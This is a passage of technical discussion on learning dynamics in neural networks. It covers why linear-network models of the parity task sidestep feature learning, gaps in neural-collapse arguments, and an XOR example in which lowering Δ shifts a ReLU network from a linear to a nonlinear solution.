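The model of the parity task explains when the abilities appear, but not how the ReLU network finds the features it needs. If the bits are 1 and −1, a parity is the product of several bits, and it has no correlation with any single one of them. A deep linear network that receives the raw bits would therefore have a data strength of zero and learn nothing, so Nam and colleagues give their model the parities as inputs. The argument about neural collapse has a similar gap, because its models treat the features as a freely adjustable matrix instead of the output of nonlinear layers.

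In the XOR example, lowering Δ from 1 to 0.5 switches a ReLU network from the linear solution to the nonlinear one, although a linear network would still separate the two classes. This supports Saxe and colleagues' caution that agreement with the linear solutions depends on the task.
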